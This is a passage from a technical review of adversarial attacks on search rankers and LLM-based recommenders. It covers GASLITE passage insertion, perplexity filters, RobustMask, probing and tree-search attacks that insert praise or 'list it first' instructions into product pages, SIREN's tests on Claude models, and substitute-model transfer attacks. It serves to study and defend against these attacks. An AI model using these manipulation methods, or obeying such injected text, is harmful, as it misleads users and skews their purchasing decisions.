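An embedding retriever has no ranking prompt and processes each document separately, so an attacker with its weights is missing much less. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attack retrievers by adding new passages to the collection. Each passage consists of a fixed message followed by 100 tokens that the search can change. The attacker collects or invents a sample $Q$ of user queries on a topic and looks for the passage $p$ that maximises

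$$\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)\right) \cdot E(p)$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. The expression in brackets is the average of the query vectors, a point in the middle of the cluster. A passage close to that point is fairly close to every query in the cluster, including ones that the attacker never thought of. With several passages to place, the attacker splits the queries into smaller clusters and aims one passage at each.

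The search is related to greedy coordinate gradient. It averages gradients over 50 slightly altered versions of the text to get better estimates, and it changes up to 20 positions per round. It also checks that each candidate keeps the same tokens when it is converted to text and tokenized again. This check is needed because an attacker can only publish text, which the retriever may split into different tokens from the ones the search chose. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, an earlier attack lost much of its strength this way.

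The attack was tested on nine retrievers searching MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. When it targeted one known user query, its passage ranked first every time on all nine models. Just pasting the query into the passage reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries. In a harder test, the attacker knew the topic (Harry Potter, for example) but not the exact queries. Ten added passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine models. When the attack targeted all queries on every subject, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

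Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried to promote an invented phone brand. They described its phone as deleting users' most important photos, and added ten passages about it to a collection full of text about iPhones and other real brands. Plain copies of the description never reached the top ten, but optimised passages got the brand into the top ten for 76% of unseen phone queries, about as often as the iPhone.

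Li and colleagues had far less success at promoting an unrelated document, but their attacker had neither the target's weights nor any user queries, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker has both, and room for 100 tokens. Being allowed to add ten new passages also matters. Anyone with a website can do this on the open web, but a shop may allow a seller only one listing per product.

Some retrievers are much easier to attack than others. Models that compare vectors by dot product score passages on vector length as well as direction, so the attack produces passages with unusually long vectors. On Contriever, a model common in earlier research, a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen query on the topic. Among models that compare only the angle between vectors, those that place all texts within a narrow range of directions seem more vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a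 correlation and do not establish the cause.

### Perplexity filters and readable attacks

Text that nobody would write is an obvious thing to filter for. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. In tests by Tang, Fan and colleagues, the strategic text sequence had average perplexities from about 1,700 to almost 200,000. The averages were between 51 and 110 for StealthRank's text, and between 13 and 35 for the text that a language model writes in Pfrommer and colleagues' attack.

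A perplexity filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, studied such filters against greedy coordinate gradient when it was used for its original purpose, getting past chatbots' safety training. The threshold is hard to set because genuine text such as model numbers and lists of specifications is also hard to predict. Ben-Tov and Sharif set it at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so the filter rejected none of them, and it still worked against their standard attack.

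A short burst of nonsense may barely raise the average perplexity of a long, ordinary listing. One remedy is to compute perplexity over a sliding window and use the highest value. Published figures are also hard to compare because they depend on which text is measured. Xing and colleagues measure the description and the added text together, and the strategic text sequence scores only 26 to 240 that way.

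Filters of this kind work as long as the attacker does not try to evade them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report on malicious text in retrieved emails, found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text. StealthRank and Rank Anything First include readability terms to evade such filters, and StealthRank also uses a list of forbidden words to evade keyword filters. Ben-Tov and Sharif likewise added a perplexity penalty to their objective. By the filter's measure, the new passages were as predictable as genuine ones, and the attack kept most of its success.

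Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, see this as a general problem in the 135 studies they reviewed. Attackers increasingly write fluent text that fits its surroundings, while many defences still assume that malicious text will stand out. An attack with a readability penalty may still be detectable, however. Nimase and colleagues found that both StealthRank and Rank Anything First made descriptions less predictable than the originals.

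Some signs of an attack are also harder to remove than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a dot-product retriever with a filter that rejects passages with unusually long vectors. When they penalised vector length in the attack's objective, the attack got past the filter but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries, because it had relied heavily on long vectors.

### What RobustMask certifies

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. Certified robustness aims to prove that no change within some limit can alter the result. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for rerankers that score one document at a time. It replaces a random selection of a document's words with mask symbols, scores the remainder, repeats this with many different selections and averages the scores. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of the masked copies will contain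 none of the changed words.

Suppose a document has $T$ words, each copy leaves $k$ of them visible, and the attacker replaces $R$. The probability that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{T}{k}$$

Scores run from 0 to 1. Copies that show none of the replaced words are identical to copies of the original document and get the same scores, so the attacker can raise the average score by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the copies that do show a replaced word. If the document in 10th place leads the one in 11th by at least $\beta\Delta$, no replacement of $R$ words can bring a lower document into the top ten.

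If a seller replaces three words in a 60-word blender listing and each copy hides 90% of the words, $\Delta$ is about 0.28. If each copy hides only 30%, $\Delta$ is about 0.98, and the 10th-place item would need a lead of nearly the whole scale to be safe in the worst case. Strong guarantees therefore require heavy masking, but at 90% the ranker has only six words of each copy to work with.

Liu and colleagues report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, against 9.5% for an earlier method that covers only synonym swaps. The attacker chooses the replaced words, so the only safe value for $\beta$ is 1. Liu and colleagues instead estimate $\beta$ by sampling positions in the document, without searching for the worst words that could go there, so their result is an estimate rather than a strict proof. Their published formula also multiplies the bound by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, the probability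 of drawing one particular mask. $\Delta$ already accounts for that probability, so the extra factor looks like a mistake. For the blender listing with six visible words, this factor is about one in 50 million, which would shrink the required lead to practically nothing. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the certified share is too high.

Even a correct certificate of this kind would be narrow. It applies to one user query and to the masked ranker, and it covers replacing up to $R$ words in a document with any others, as long as the document's length stays the same. It guarantees that lower documents stay out of the top $K$, but it doesn't guarantee the order within the top $K$. It doesn't cover attacks that add text to a description, as the strategic text sequence, StealthRank and Rank Anything First do, or attacks that add whole passages, as Ben-Tov and Sharif's does.

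To test the defence against attacks that insert text, Liu and colleagues converted them into replacements by putting the inserted words at the start of the document and cutting the same number from the end, changing at most 5% of the content. With 90% of words masked, the success rate of keyword stuffing against a BERT reranker fell from 92.9% to 11.9%, and that of Wu and colleagues' synonym attack fell from 78.6% to 23.8%. (The paper's table labels these as the defence's success rates, but they only make sense as the attacker's.) With 30% masked, keyword stuffing still succeeded 64.3% of the time. The defence barely affected ordinary ranking quality, but the ranker has to score many masked copies of each document. Liu and colleagues tried between 50 and 200 copies. With 50, ranking a shortlist of 100 documents takes 5,000 passes through the model instead of 100.

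## Attacks that learn by probing the deployed ranker

An attacker without a ranker's weights can still learn from it by probing it repeatedly. The attacker changes the text, runs a user query to find the target item's new position, keeps or discards the change, and tries another. Seeing the item's position is enough, because the attacker only needs to know whether the new draft did better than the old one.

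Attackers usually turn the position into points. If the ranker shows $K$ places and the target item is in place $r$, its score is

$$s = \max(K - r + 1,\ 0)$$

In a list of ten, first place is worth 10 points, tenth place is worth 1, and an item that doesn't appear gets 0. Pfrommer and colleagues look for text that raises this score. Tang and colleagues try to push passages down by lowering a weighted version of it. Their loop stops when no single synonym swap helps, so it can miss two swaps that would have worked together.

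Attacking without gradients takes more steps, as Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed for image classifiers in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack uses only the final label and needs many more iterations than gradient attacks, but it fools classifiers with changes about as small.

### How many probes an attack needs

The number of probes an attack needs depends a lot on how good its proposed changes are. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, attacked image search at the Chinese retailer JD with an optimiser that uses no information about the content. A shopper there uploads a photo and gets 50 similar products. The attack changes the uploaded photo rather than a product listing, and tries to put the top few results into an order the attacker chose beforehand. The optimiser makes small random changes to the pixels and uses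 the resulting orders to estimate which changes to make next. In the example shown, it reached the chosen order after 200 probes, which took about 170 seconds.

A language model can make better guesses because it can read the documents that rank higher. In *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pick five higher-ranked documents in each round and rewrite the target document once in imitation of each, changing more words where the gap in rank was larger. They tested the rewrites on the ranker, kept the best and repeated this for five rounds. This took 25 probes, compared with an average of 218 for Wu and colleagues' synonym attack, which also uses probes to train a substitute model.

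The hardest targets in these tests were the bottom five documents in a list of 100. Against a ranker distilled from ChatGPT, the 25-probe attack got 32% of them into the top ten, and the synonym attack got 7%. But pasting words from the user query into the document, without any probes, got 20% there. So probing doesn't guarantee a better result than pasting in query words. The language model's rewrites were also harder to spot than pasted words. Human annotators took 85% of the rewrites for unaltered documents, compared with 89% of the documents that really were unaltered and 12% of the texts with pasted words.

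The attacker in these tests also sees all 100 places, so no climb goes unseen.

### Tree search on product pages

Pfrommer and colleagues applied the loop to language models that recommend products. They collected 1,147 pages from manufacturers' websites in 50 product categories, from shampoo to lawn mowers, and ran their experiments on eight brands per category, with one page each. In each category, they tried to promote the product that ranked lowest on average.

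Their method adapts a tree search that other researchers built to get past chatbots' safety training. An attacking language model starts with three draft insertions. In each round, it writes three revisions of every draft kept so far, after reading that draft's earlier versions, the recommender's replies and the scores. The search keeps the five revisions with the best average scores, and it ends after five rounds or when a draft averages more than 7 points out of 8. With these settings, a search can test at most about 70 drafts.

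| Recommending model | Average places gained | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76% |
| Sonar Large Online (text prepared on GPT-4 Turbo) | 2.89 | 54% |

An item in a list of eight can gain at most seven places, so the first four rows correspond to normalised rank gains between about 0.48 and 0.86. These gains are high partly because every target started at the bottom.

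Pfrommer and colleagues swapped product names between pages and found that, without any attack, GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on the name and hardly at all on the page. Yet text inserted into the page changed its ranking substantially. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears. Most of the texts the search found mixed praise for the product with an order to list it first.

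The last row of the table comes from the test on Perplexity's online model, which read the altered pages from the researchers' own server. Pfrommer and colleagues also tried the public perplexity.ai search tool by hand in May 2024, with one altered page for a Smeg blender and two ordinary pages for its rivals. The tool tended to recommend blenders from other sources without the inserted text, but consistently recommended the Smeg when the text was present. Two of its answers repeated a sentence from the inserted text word for word. Pfrommer and colleagues stress that this is anecdotal, but a repeated sentence is good evidence that the text caused the recommendation.

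Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, object that optimisation attacks often need complicated iteration or white-box access. Tree search needs iteration but not white-box access, and Pfrommer and colleagues spent only about $515 in all, or under $3 for each product on each model. They kept the searches shallow to save money, so a company with one product to promote could probably get better results by searching deeper. However, the models they tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would respond to the same texts.

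### SIREN

Caville and colleagues ran a newer test, SIREN, on two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model four user queries, which asked for restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza in named cities, making eight settings in total. The business they wanted to promote was missing from the model's original answer in seven settings and ranked third out of three in the other.

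They listed 23 techniques for editing a page. Each technique specifies where the new text goes (the visible text, the attributes of links and images, or the page's metadata), whether the new text makes a claim or gives an instruction, and whether it is plain or encoded. Each trial uses one technique. In each round, an attacking model edits the original page, the target model answers the user query with the edited page among its sources, and a third model extracts the business's rank from the answer. The attacking model receives the answer and the rank before its next attempt. The trial ends when the business ranks first or after 20 rounds.

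This happened in 62 of 124 trials. Caville and colleagues first tried all 23 techniques on two of the user queries, where 40 of 92 trials succeeded. They then took eight techniques that had done well and tried them on the other two queries, where 22 of 32 succeeded. The overall success rate of 50% therefore gives extra weight to the better techniques. Success also varied between settings, from 26% to 78% in the tests of all 23 techniques, and trials in one setting share the same page and rivals, so the 124 trials are much less informative than 124 independent ones.

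A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so an attacker who gets 20 attempts might succeed by luck. To check for this, Caville and colleagues ran the unedited pages 160 times, and the business never came first. They also replayed each of the 62 successful edits in ten fresh sessions, and the business came first in 80.5% of them on average. Thirty-seven of the edits worked every time and two never did. The edits held up much better on Haiku (94%) than on Sonnet (58%), where the business dropped out of the ranking in about a quarter of the replays. If failed trials count as zero, an average trial produced an edit that puts the business first about 40% of the time.

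More rounds clearly helped. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt and 40 within five. In the full tests on Sonnet, none succeeded at the first attempt, 4% did within five and 26% within 20. It is less clear whether the attacking model learned from the feedback, because 20 independent guesses would also succeed more often than one. Caville and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the attack with independent guesses.

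The one trial described in detail could reflect either learning or luck. Broad praise for a tour operator got it only an honourable mention from Sonnet. In the seventh round, the attacking model identified that the answers cited specific review figures for the rivals, invented similar ones for the operator, and got it into second place. The model then overdid this, and the operator fell out of the list. In the ninth round, it returned to roughly the seventh-round edits, and the operator came first. Copying the rivals' kind of evidence looks like learning, but the final step from second to first may have been luck.

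Feedback from the model being attacked seems to matter. For the two user queries that allowed a comparison, edits found on Haiku put the business first on Sonnet in only 18% and 22% of replays.

### Why claims beat instructions

The techniques that worked best made claims about the business, for example in an invented list of editors' favourites. Instructions telling the model how to rank mostly failed. Caville and colleagues compared claims and instructions in the same part of the page and with the same encoding. In plain visible text, claims had an average normalised rank gain of 0.96 and instructions 0.21. In link and image attributes, the figures were 0.56 and 0.15. The gap was smaller for encoded text (0.50 against 0.38), and neither kind of encoded text in this comparison had any effect on Sonnet. These figures use the best rank over all rounds, so they overstate the typical gain for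 both claims and instructions.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because one of the three visible-instruction techniques tells the model to avoid a rival, an indirect way to reach first place. Without that technique, visible instructions still reached first place in only 2 of 8 trials, compared with 10 of 12 for claims.

The likely reason is that an instruction looks out of place on a web page. Sonnet's answers sometimes named a page and pointed out that it contained embedded instructions. A false claim looks more ordinary, since plenty of hotels call themselves the best in town. In the tour operator trial, the answer that ranked the business second attributed the invented figures to the business ("claiming to be"), while the answer that ranked it first stated them as fact. Caville and colleagues suggest that a system could discount a ranking that only one page asserts, but they didn't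 test this. They also didn't test whether true claims would have worked as well, which matters to an honest hotel owner.

Instructions worked much better in *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), where language models chose between two passages at a time. Text that tried to replace the model's task reversed the choice in 82% to 100% of cases. When the models ranked a whole list, text that changed the criteria for a good passage usually worked better. So the advantage of claims in SIREN, which was found in two models from one company, may depend on the ranking format and on how well the newer Claude models resist instructions in web pages.

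### The attacker's access and the experimenter's

Caville and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker who owns a website, but the researchers had a developer account with Anthropic, which is a much better position for an attacker. Anthropic lets developers fetch a web page's text and later return it to the model as a search result, so the researchers' edited page always reached the model and they saw the answer at once.

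A hotel owner who edits a live page has to wait until a search engine has processed the new version, and the search may not return the page at all. Twenty rounds could take weeks or months. Pfrommer and colleagues' test on Perplexity avoided this obstacle by giving the model the pages' addresses. They found that their inserted texts hardly changed a page's embedding (the median similarity to the original was 0.93, against 0.47 for unrelated pages), which suggests that retrieval would treat the altered page much like the old one. However, this check used a single embedding model and doesn't show whether edited pages would survive live retrieval.

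But a hotel owner can open a developer account too. The owner could test drafts on saved copies of the competing pages, using the same model as the chatbot, and publish only the best one. This removes the wait for feedback and most of the risk that somebody notices the bad drafts. The owner would then be probing a test version of the chatbot, which may differ from the real one in its ranking prompt and sources, so it is unknown how much of the 80% success in fresh sessions would carry over.

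Experimenters also work under restrictions that attackers ignore. In 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested attacks through user-generated pages on three open-source research agents. According to Search Engine Land, they did not test OpenAI's and Google's agents because that would have required publishing altered content on the open web. Caville and colleagues edited only saved copies. The lack of published live attacks is therefore weak evidence that live attacks fail.

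### Limits on probing as a defence

An operator can try to make probing slow, expensive or confusing. The simplest measure is a cap on probes. JD allowed each free user 500 searches a day, and Zhou and colleagues' attack succeeded within that limit. SIREN suggests how a much tighter cap would affect an attack on a language-model ranker. A limit of five rounds would have cut the success rate from 50% to 32%. Caville and colleagues chose their budget for other reasons, but this is the nearest thing to a test of a cap on such a ranker. A cap that low would annoy ordinary shoppers, and an attacker could presumably get round it by waiting a day or using several accounts.

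Probes also cost money. The eight SIREN runs used 444 million tokens over 124 trials, or about 3.6 million per trial, mostly because the target model had to reread all the sources each time. That expense is a nuisance for researchers running many trials, but it probably wouldn't deter a hotel that needs one good edit.

Withholding relevance scores does little against these attacks, since none of them needs the scores. JD's interface did return similarity scores, but Zhou and colleagues deliberately ignored them to make their test harder. Showing fewer results works better. In Zhou and colleagues' laboratory tests on product photos, the attacker tried to put the top ten results in a chosen order. Agreement with that order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.33 when the attacker saw the whole ranking, 0.30 with 50 visible results and 0.10 with only ten. Part of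 the drop occurs because the measure penalises the attacker when an item falls out of view, and applying these image results to text would be a guess. An operator also has to show users some results, and a seller whose item is already on the first page still gets feedback.

Shuffling the items each time a language model ranks them adds noise to every probe. If the attacker averages several replies, the noise shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many probes. None of these studies tested shuffling as a defence. Pfrommer and colleagues shuffled the products in their own search and still succeeded with two replies per draft, which suggests that the extra probing is manageable. Shuffling may even help the attacker, as it did in Kumar and Lakkaraju's search.

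Google has patented a way for a search engine to mislead someone who is probing it. When a page's rank should change, the engine first moves it through temporary ranks. In one example, the rank moves gradually to its new value over about 70 days. If each probe took that long, SIREN's 20 rounds would take almost four years. In another example, the rank falls for about 20 days before it rises, and a third version adds random changes. The engine can also monitor how the page's owner reacts, since somebody who quickly undoes an edit after a false drop is probably trying to manipulate the ranking.

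The patent's examples concern links between pages, but the method would also apply to edited text. Search Engine Journal says every search marketer has run into this at some point. The patent contains a design but no measurements, so it doesn't show that Google uses the method or that it works. The method would also delay the reward for honest improvements. It depends on a stored rank that the engine can adjust slowly, and a chatbot that rereads the pages for each answer may not have one. It also wouldn't slow down a seller who does all the probing on another model and publishes only the finished text.

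## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

A seller who can't see a ranker's weights, and doesn't want to test every draft on it, can work on a different model. The seller finds or trains a substitute that orders items roughly as the target ranker does, computes gradients on the substitute and publishes only the finished text. If $g$ is the substitute, $f$ the target and $x_0$ the original listing, the seller looks for

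$$x' = \arg\min_{x} \mathcal{L}_g(x)$$

and hopes that $f$ also ranks $x'$ higher than $x_0$. This turns a black-box problem into a white-box one, so the seller can use any of the gradient attacks. The catch is that the text has to transfer.

The substitute $g$ and the target $f$ can agree about ordinary listings and still disagree about $x'$. A gradient search on $g$ tends to find text that $g$ mistakenly scores too high, so the attack works only if $f$ makes similar mistakes. Attackers can train a substitute on rankings collected by probing the target, or they can download a ready-made model without contacting the target and rely on good rankers behaving similarly.

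### Substitutes trained on the target's rankings

Wu and colleagues trained their substitute in 2022, when a typical neural reranker was built on BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Both their target and their substitute started out as BERT. For each user query, they labelled the document that the target ranked first ($d^+$) as relevant and the other 99 ($d^-$) as irrelevant, and trained the substitute to minimise

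$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - g(q, d^+) + g(q, d^-)\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the substitute scores the target's favourite at least one point above the rest.

The attack then computes the substitute's gradient at each word. The gradient's size shows how much the word matters to the ranking, and the attack picks the 50 most important words in a document, or 20 in a short passage. The gradient's direction shows how each word's vector should move, and the attack picks the synonym whose vector is closest to the shifted one. It then tries each synonym on the target and keeps it only if the document rises in the ranking. Each document therefore needs up to 50 queries to the target, in addition to those used to train the substitute. Wu and colleagues don't report how many queries the training took.

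The attack raised 96.7% of the targeted documents, which had ranked between 11th and 100th, and 91.4% of passages. However, a rise of even one place counted as a success. In the printed example, a document moves from 60th to 35th. The edits changed only 4.0% of the words in a document and 7.8% in a passage.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the substitute. When Wu and colleagues shifted the word vectors at random instead of along the gradient, the attack still raised 94.7% of documents. A version that skipped the tests on the target and allowed any replacement word, not just synonyms, raised 39.6% of documents with the gradient's direction and 5.8% without it. So the substitute's gradients carry over to the target, but an attacker who can probe the target about every word hardly needs them.

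In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) stopped querying the target once they had trained their substitute. They also got more training data from each ranked list by using pairs of passages, treating the higher-ranked one as the better answer. A list of 29 passages contains 406 such pairs. They drew about 2.7 million pairs from the target's rankings for 6,980 user queries. The paper doesn't report how many times they queried the target, but one ranked list per user query would supply all the pairs.

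The researchers imitated two rerankers, MiniLM and BERT-Large, using a substitute that had already learned to rank from an unrelated public collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. After the imitation training, its top ten passages overlapped 77.0% with MiniLM's and 71.3% with BERT-Large's. Two models that the researchers trained in the same way from different random starting points overlapped 75.3%, so by this measure the copy of MiniLM was about as close as a copy is likely to get.

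The attack adds six words to the front of a passage and penalizes text that reads badly or doesn't fit the passage. It targeted the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each user query. The table gives the share that reached the top 100.

| Target ranker | Tested on the substitute itself | Tested on the target | Tested on the target, using the other target's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 25.8% | 15.2% | 6.0% |
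| BERT-Large | 22.0% | 21.6% | 19.4% |

Text written to attack BERT-Large lost almost none of its success when transferred from the substitute to the target, while text written to attack MiniLM lost about two fifths, even though MiniLM's substitute agreed more closely with its target on ordinary passages. With only two targets this could be chance, but it suggests that such agreement predicts transfer poorly. Training the substitute on MiniLM's own rankings clearly helped. The trained substitute got 10.2% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with only 2.4% for a ranker of the same design that had not been trained on those rankings.

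The paper's introduction gives higher figures, with nearly 98% of passages rising in rank and nearly 40% reaching the top 100. These match the results of the runs without the penalties for unnatural text.

### The 2023 comparison with white-box access

*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares black-box and white-box versions of one attack. The attack looks for a single edit that raises a document for a group of user queries, such as "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". The edit is either a five-word phrase at the start of the document or up to 50 synonym swaps. The attack chooses one change at a time by reinforcement learning, using the substitute model to compute the reward. The reward is positive only if the document overtakes a chosen rival for every user query in the group.

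The documents started near the bottom of a list of 100. With the added phrase, the black-box attack raised them 36.7 places on average and the white-box attack 37.2. With synonyms, the gains were 27.8 and 28.4. On a second collection of web pages, the black-box and white-box results differed by at most 0.1 places. Liu and colleagues conclude that the substitute is good enough to mimic the target.

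However, they describe the white-box run as setting the substitute as the target and keeping everything else the same. Read literally, this means neither run used the original ranker's gradients. The comparison then shows that text optimised on the substitute was almost as effective against the original ranker, but not how well an attacker with the original ranker's weights would have done.

Their evidence that the two models are alike is also indirect. They report MRR@10, the average over all user queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if that document is outside the top ten. On a scale of 0 to 100, the target scored 38.61 and the substitute 35.40. The substitute is therefore nearly as accurate, but two equally accurate rankers can fail on different user queries. The small loss in transfer is better evidence of similarity than these scores.

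This was also close to the easiest case for transfer. Both models were BERT, the substitute had learned from the target's rankings, and the attacker knew every user query in the group. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the attack on the same documents.

They did make the attacker's task harder in one respect, by retraining the target four times during the attack. When the retraining only added new documents, the average gain from the phrase dipped to 34.2 places. When the target also learned to treat documents that had suddenly climbed more than 20 places as irrelevant, the gain fell to 17.4. The attacker could update the substitute after each round, so an attacker with an outdated substitute would presumably have done worse.

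All three studies also tried pasting in words from the user query, which needs no substitute. In the 2023 study this gained 32.6 places, close to the 36.7 gained by the optimised phrase. Pasting raised more passages but slightly fewer documents than Wu and colleagues' attack, and in *Order-Disorder* it moved about 90% of passages into the top 100. But human annotators judged at most 10% of the pasted texts to be normal, compared with 70% to 85% of the texts from the studies' own attacks. For an attacker who knows the user query, the main benefit of a substitute seems to be that the manipulated text is harder to spot.

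### Training a writer instead of a substitute

In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on a substitute is a weakness because an attack becomes less effective the more the substitute differs from the target in architecture or training data. They use the target's rankings to train a language model that writes attacks.

First, a language model reads the top-ranked passages for a user query and writes sentences meant to promote another document. The researchers insert the sentences at several positions in that document, have the target rank the resulting versions, and record how far the document moves. The language model revises its sentences based on these results. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the collected examples and train it further to prefer sentences that produced larger gains. The trained model can then write an attack for a new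 document in a single attempt, without querying the target or a substitute.

Bigdeli and colleagues report that this attack beat earlier ones and also worked on embedding models and language-model rerankers. The attacker still needs many probes but makes them all before the attack. The trained writer may also have learned the quirks of the ranker that scored its text, as a substitute would. Its success on other kinds of ranker suggests that it learned something more general, perhaps how to write a sentence that appears to answer the query.

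### Ready-made substitutes

Li and colleagues, whose attacker hides documents without any contact with the target, use Qwen1.5-4B, an open language model from Alibaba, as the substitute. Because the attacker doesn't know the user query, the same model also invents queries that the document would answer. The attack adds ten tokens to the document and looks for the ones that solve

$$\min_{x'} \max_{q \in S} \mathrm{sim}\left(g(x'), g(q)\right)$$

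where $S$ is the set of invented queries and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are. The tokens push the document away from whichever query is closest to it. The attack also rewrites the queries to pull them back towards the document, so the tokens have to work against many queries, including ones that the attacker did not think of. This takes about 23 seconds per document.

Li and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about transfer. They call a retriever precise on a topic if any two texts on that topic are more similar to each other, by some margin, than texts on the topic are to most off-topic texts. Suppose that, on the substitute, the added tokens make a document less similar to every text on its topic than any two of those texts are to each other. They prove that a precise target will then probably place the document far from the user query as well. The probability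 is the share of off-topic texts that the target separates by the required margin.

The proof treats the edited document as off-topic because the substitute places it outside the cluster. But a blender listing with ten stray tokens at the end is still about blenders. If it counts as on-topic, the definition of a precise target implies the opposite, that the listing stays close to queries about blenders. The theorem therefore assumes much of what it should prove, that the target will make the same mistake as the substitute. The probability is also doubtful because it describes ordinary off-topic texts, and the attacker's text isn't ordinary.

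The assumption that topics form clusters holds up better. Li and colleagues had a language model write ten short documents on each of 24 topics and embedded them with Qwen1.5-7B. With a margin of zero, between 85% and 100% of off-topic texts met the definition's separation requirement for the 16 topics in their main table. With a margin of 0.3, the share ranged from zero for comedy films to 87.8% for chemical engineering.

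Li and colleagues also tested transfer directly, using a simplified version of the theorem in which the topic consists of one document and one user query. When the attack succeeded on the substitute, the target's similarity also fell in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the subject, but by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 8%. They regard this as partial support for the theorem. The result suggests weak transfer, but ten random tokens might also lower the similarity more often than not, and the attacks they compare theirs with don't include that control.

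The attack that Li and colleagues recommend compares the vectors that the substitute assigns to individual tokens in its first layer, before it has processed them in context, rather than the final vectors that the theorem is about. Averaged over the four subjects tested, using first-layer vectors reduced the share of relevant documents in Qwen1.5-7B's top 50 from 44.2% to 37.5%, while using final vectors reduced it only to about 43.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that changes in the early layers have more influence, but they don't have a theory of why these changes transfer.

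The main test covers seven retrievers, using questions in economics, psychology, biology and robotics that were chosen to be difficult for search. The table gives the average share of relevant documents in the top 50.

| Target retriever | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| SFR-Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 40.5% |
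| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The largest drop was on Qwen1.5-7B, a bigger version of the substitute, where about 15% of the relevant documents it used to find disappeared from its top 50. The drop on E5-Mistral shows that the attack can also work outside the substitute's own family, but the loss was between 3% and 6% on most of the other models and about 1% on Qwen3. Li and colleagues speculate that Qwen3's developers trained it to resist added text. An attacker trying to remove one particular page from the results would usually fail.

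Allowing more tokens made little difference, but placing them at the beginning or end of the document worked better than placing them in the middle. The tokens raised the perplexity of every document. Even so, in collections of over 50,000 documents, at most 11% of the edited documents had higher perplexity than the genuine document ranked 100th by perplexity. A perplexity filter would therefore miss most of them. A person would probably notice the edits, since the printed example is a biology article that ends in a string of programming terms, and on Wikipedia somebody would likely delete the string.

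### Shadow models and probing on chatbots

In *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both a substitute model and direct probing on the same task. They collected ten-product lists from Amazon in 15 categories and tried to move the last product to the top. The rankers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, all of which now have successors.

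Their substitute, or "shadow model", is Llama-3.1-8B. They put a few examples of the target's inputs and rankings into its prompt, without training it, so that it answers like the target. They then run a gradient search over 20 tokens for 2,000 rounds. In the probing version, the target model writes an argument or a customer review in favour of the product. The attacker adds this text to the listing, checks the new ranking and prompts the model for revisions until the order is close enough to the desired one.

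Probing did much better than the strings from the shadow model, which had less success on all four models. With the better kind of text for each model, probing moved the product to first place in 80.3% of cases on average. Without an attack, the product never ranked first.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the two versions also produce different kinds of text. The shadow model's strings were gibberish, with a perplexity between 1,000 and 2,000, while ordinary listings scored about 30 and the reviews only slightly more. A large chatbot may give more weight to a plausible review than to gibberish, regardless of how the attacker produced it.

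Another test by Jin and colleagues, on home and kitchen products, gives some support to this explanation. They used plain Llama-3.1-8B, without examples from the target, to prepare text with several older attacks. Kumar and Lakkaraju's attack, which also produces gibberish, did about as well as the shadow model's strings, so the examples in the prompt seem to have added little. StealthRank and Rank Anything First, which optimise for readable text, generally did better than the strings, but their success varied more between chatbots. None of the older attacks matched the reviews and arguments written with probing.

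### When transfer fails, and what secrecy protects

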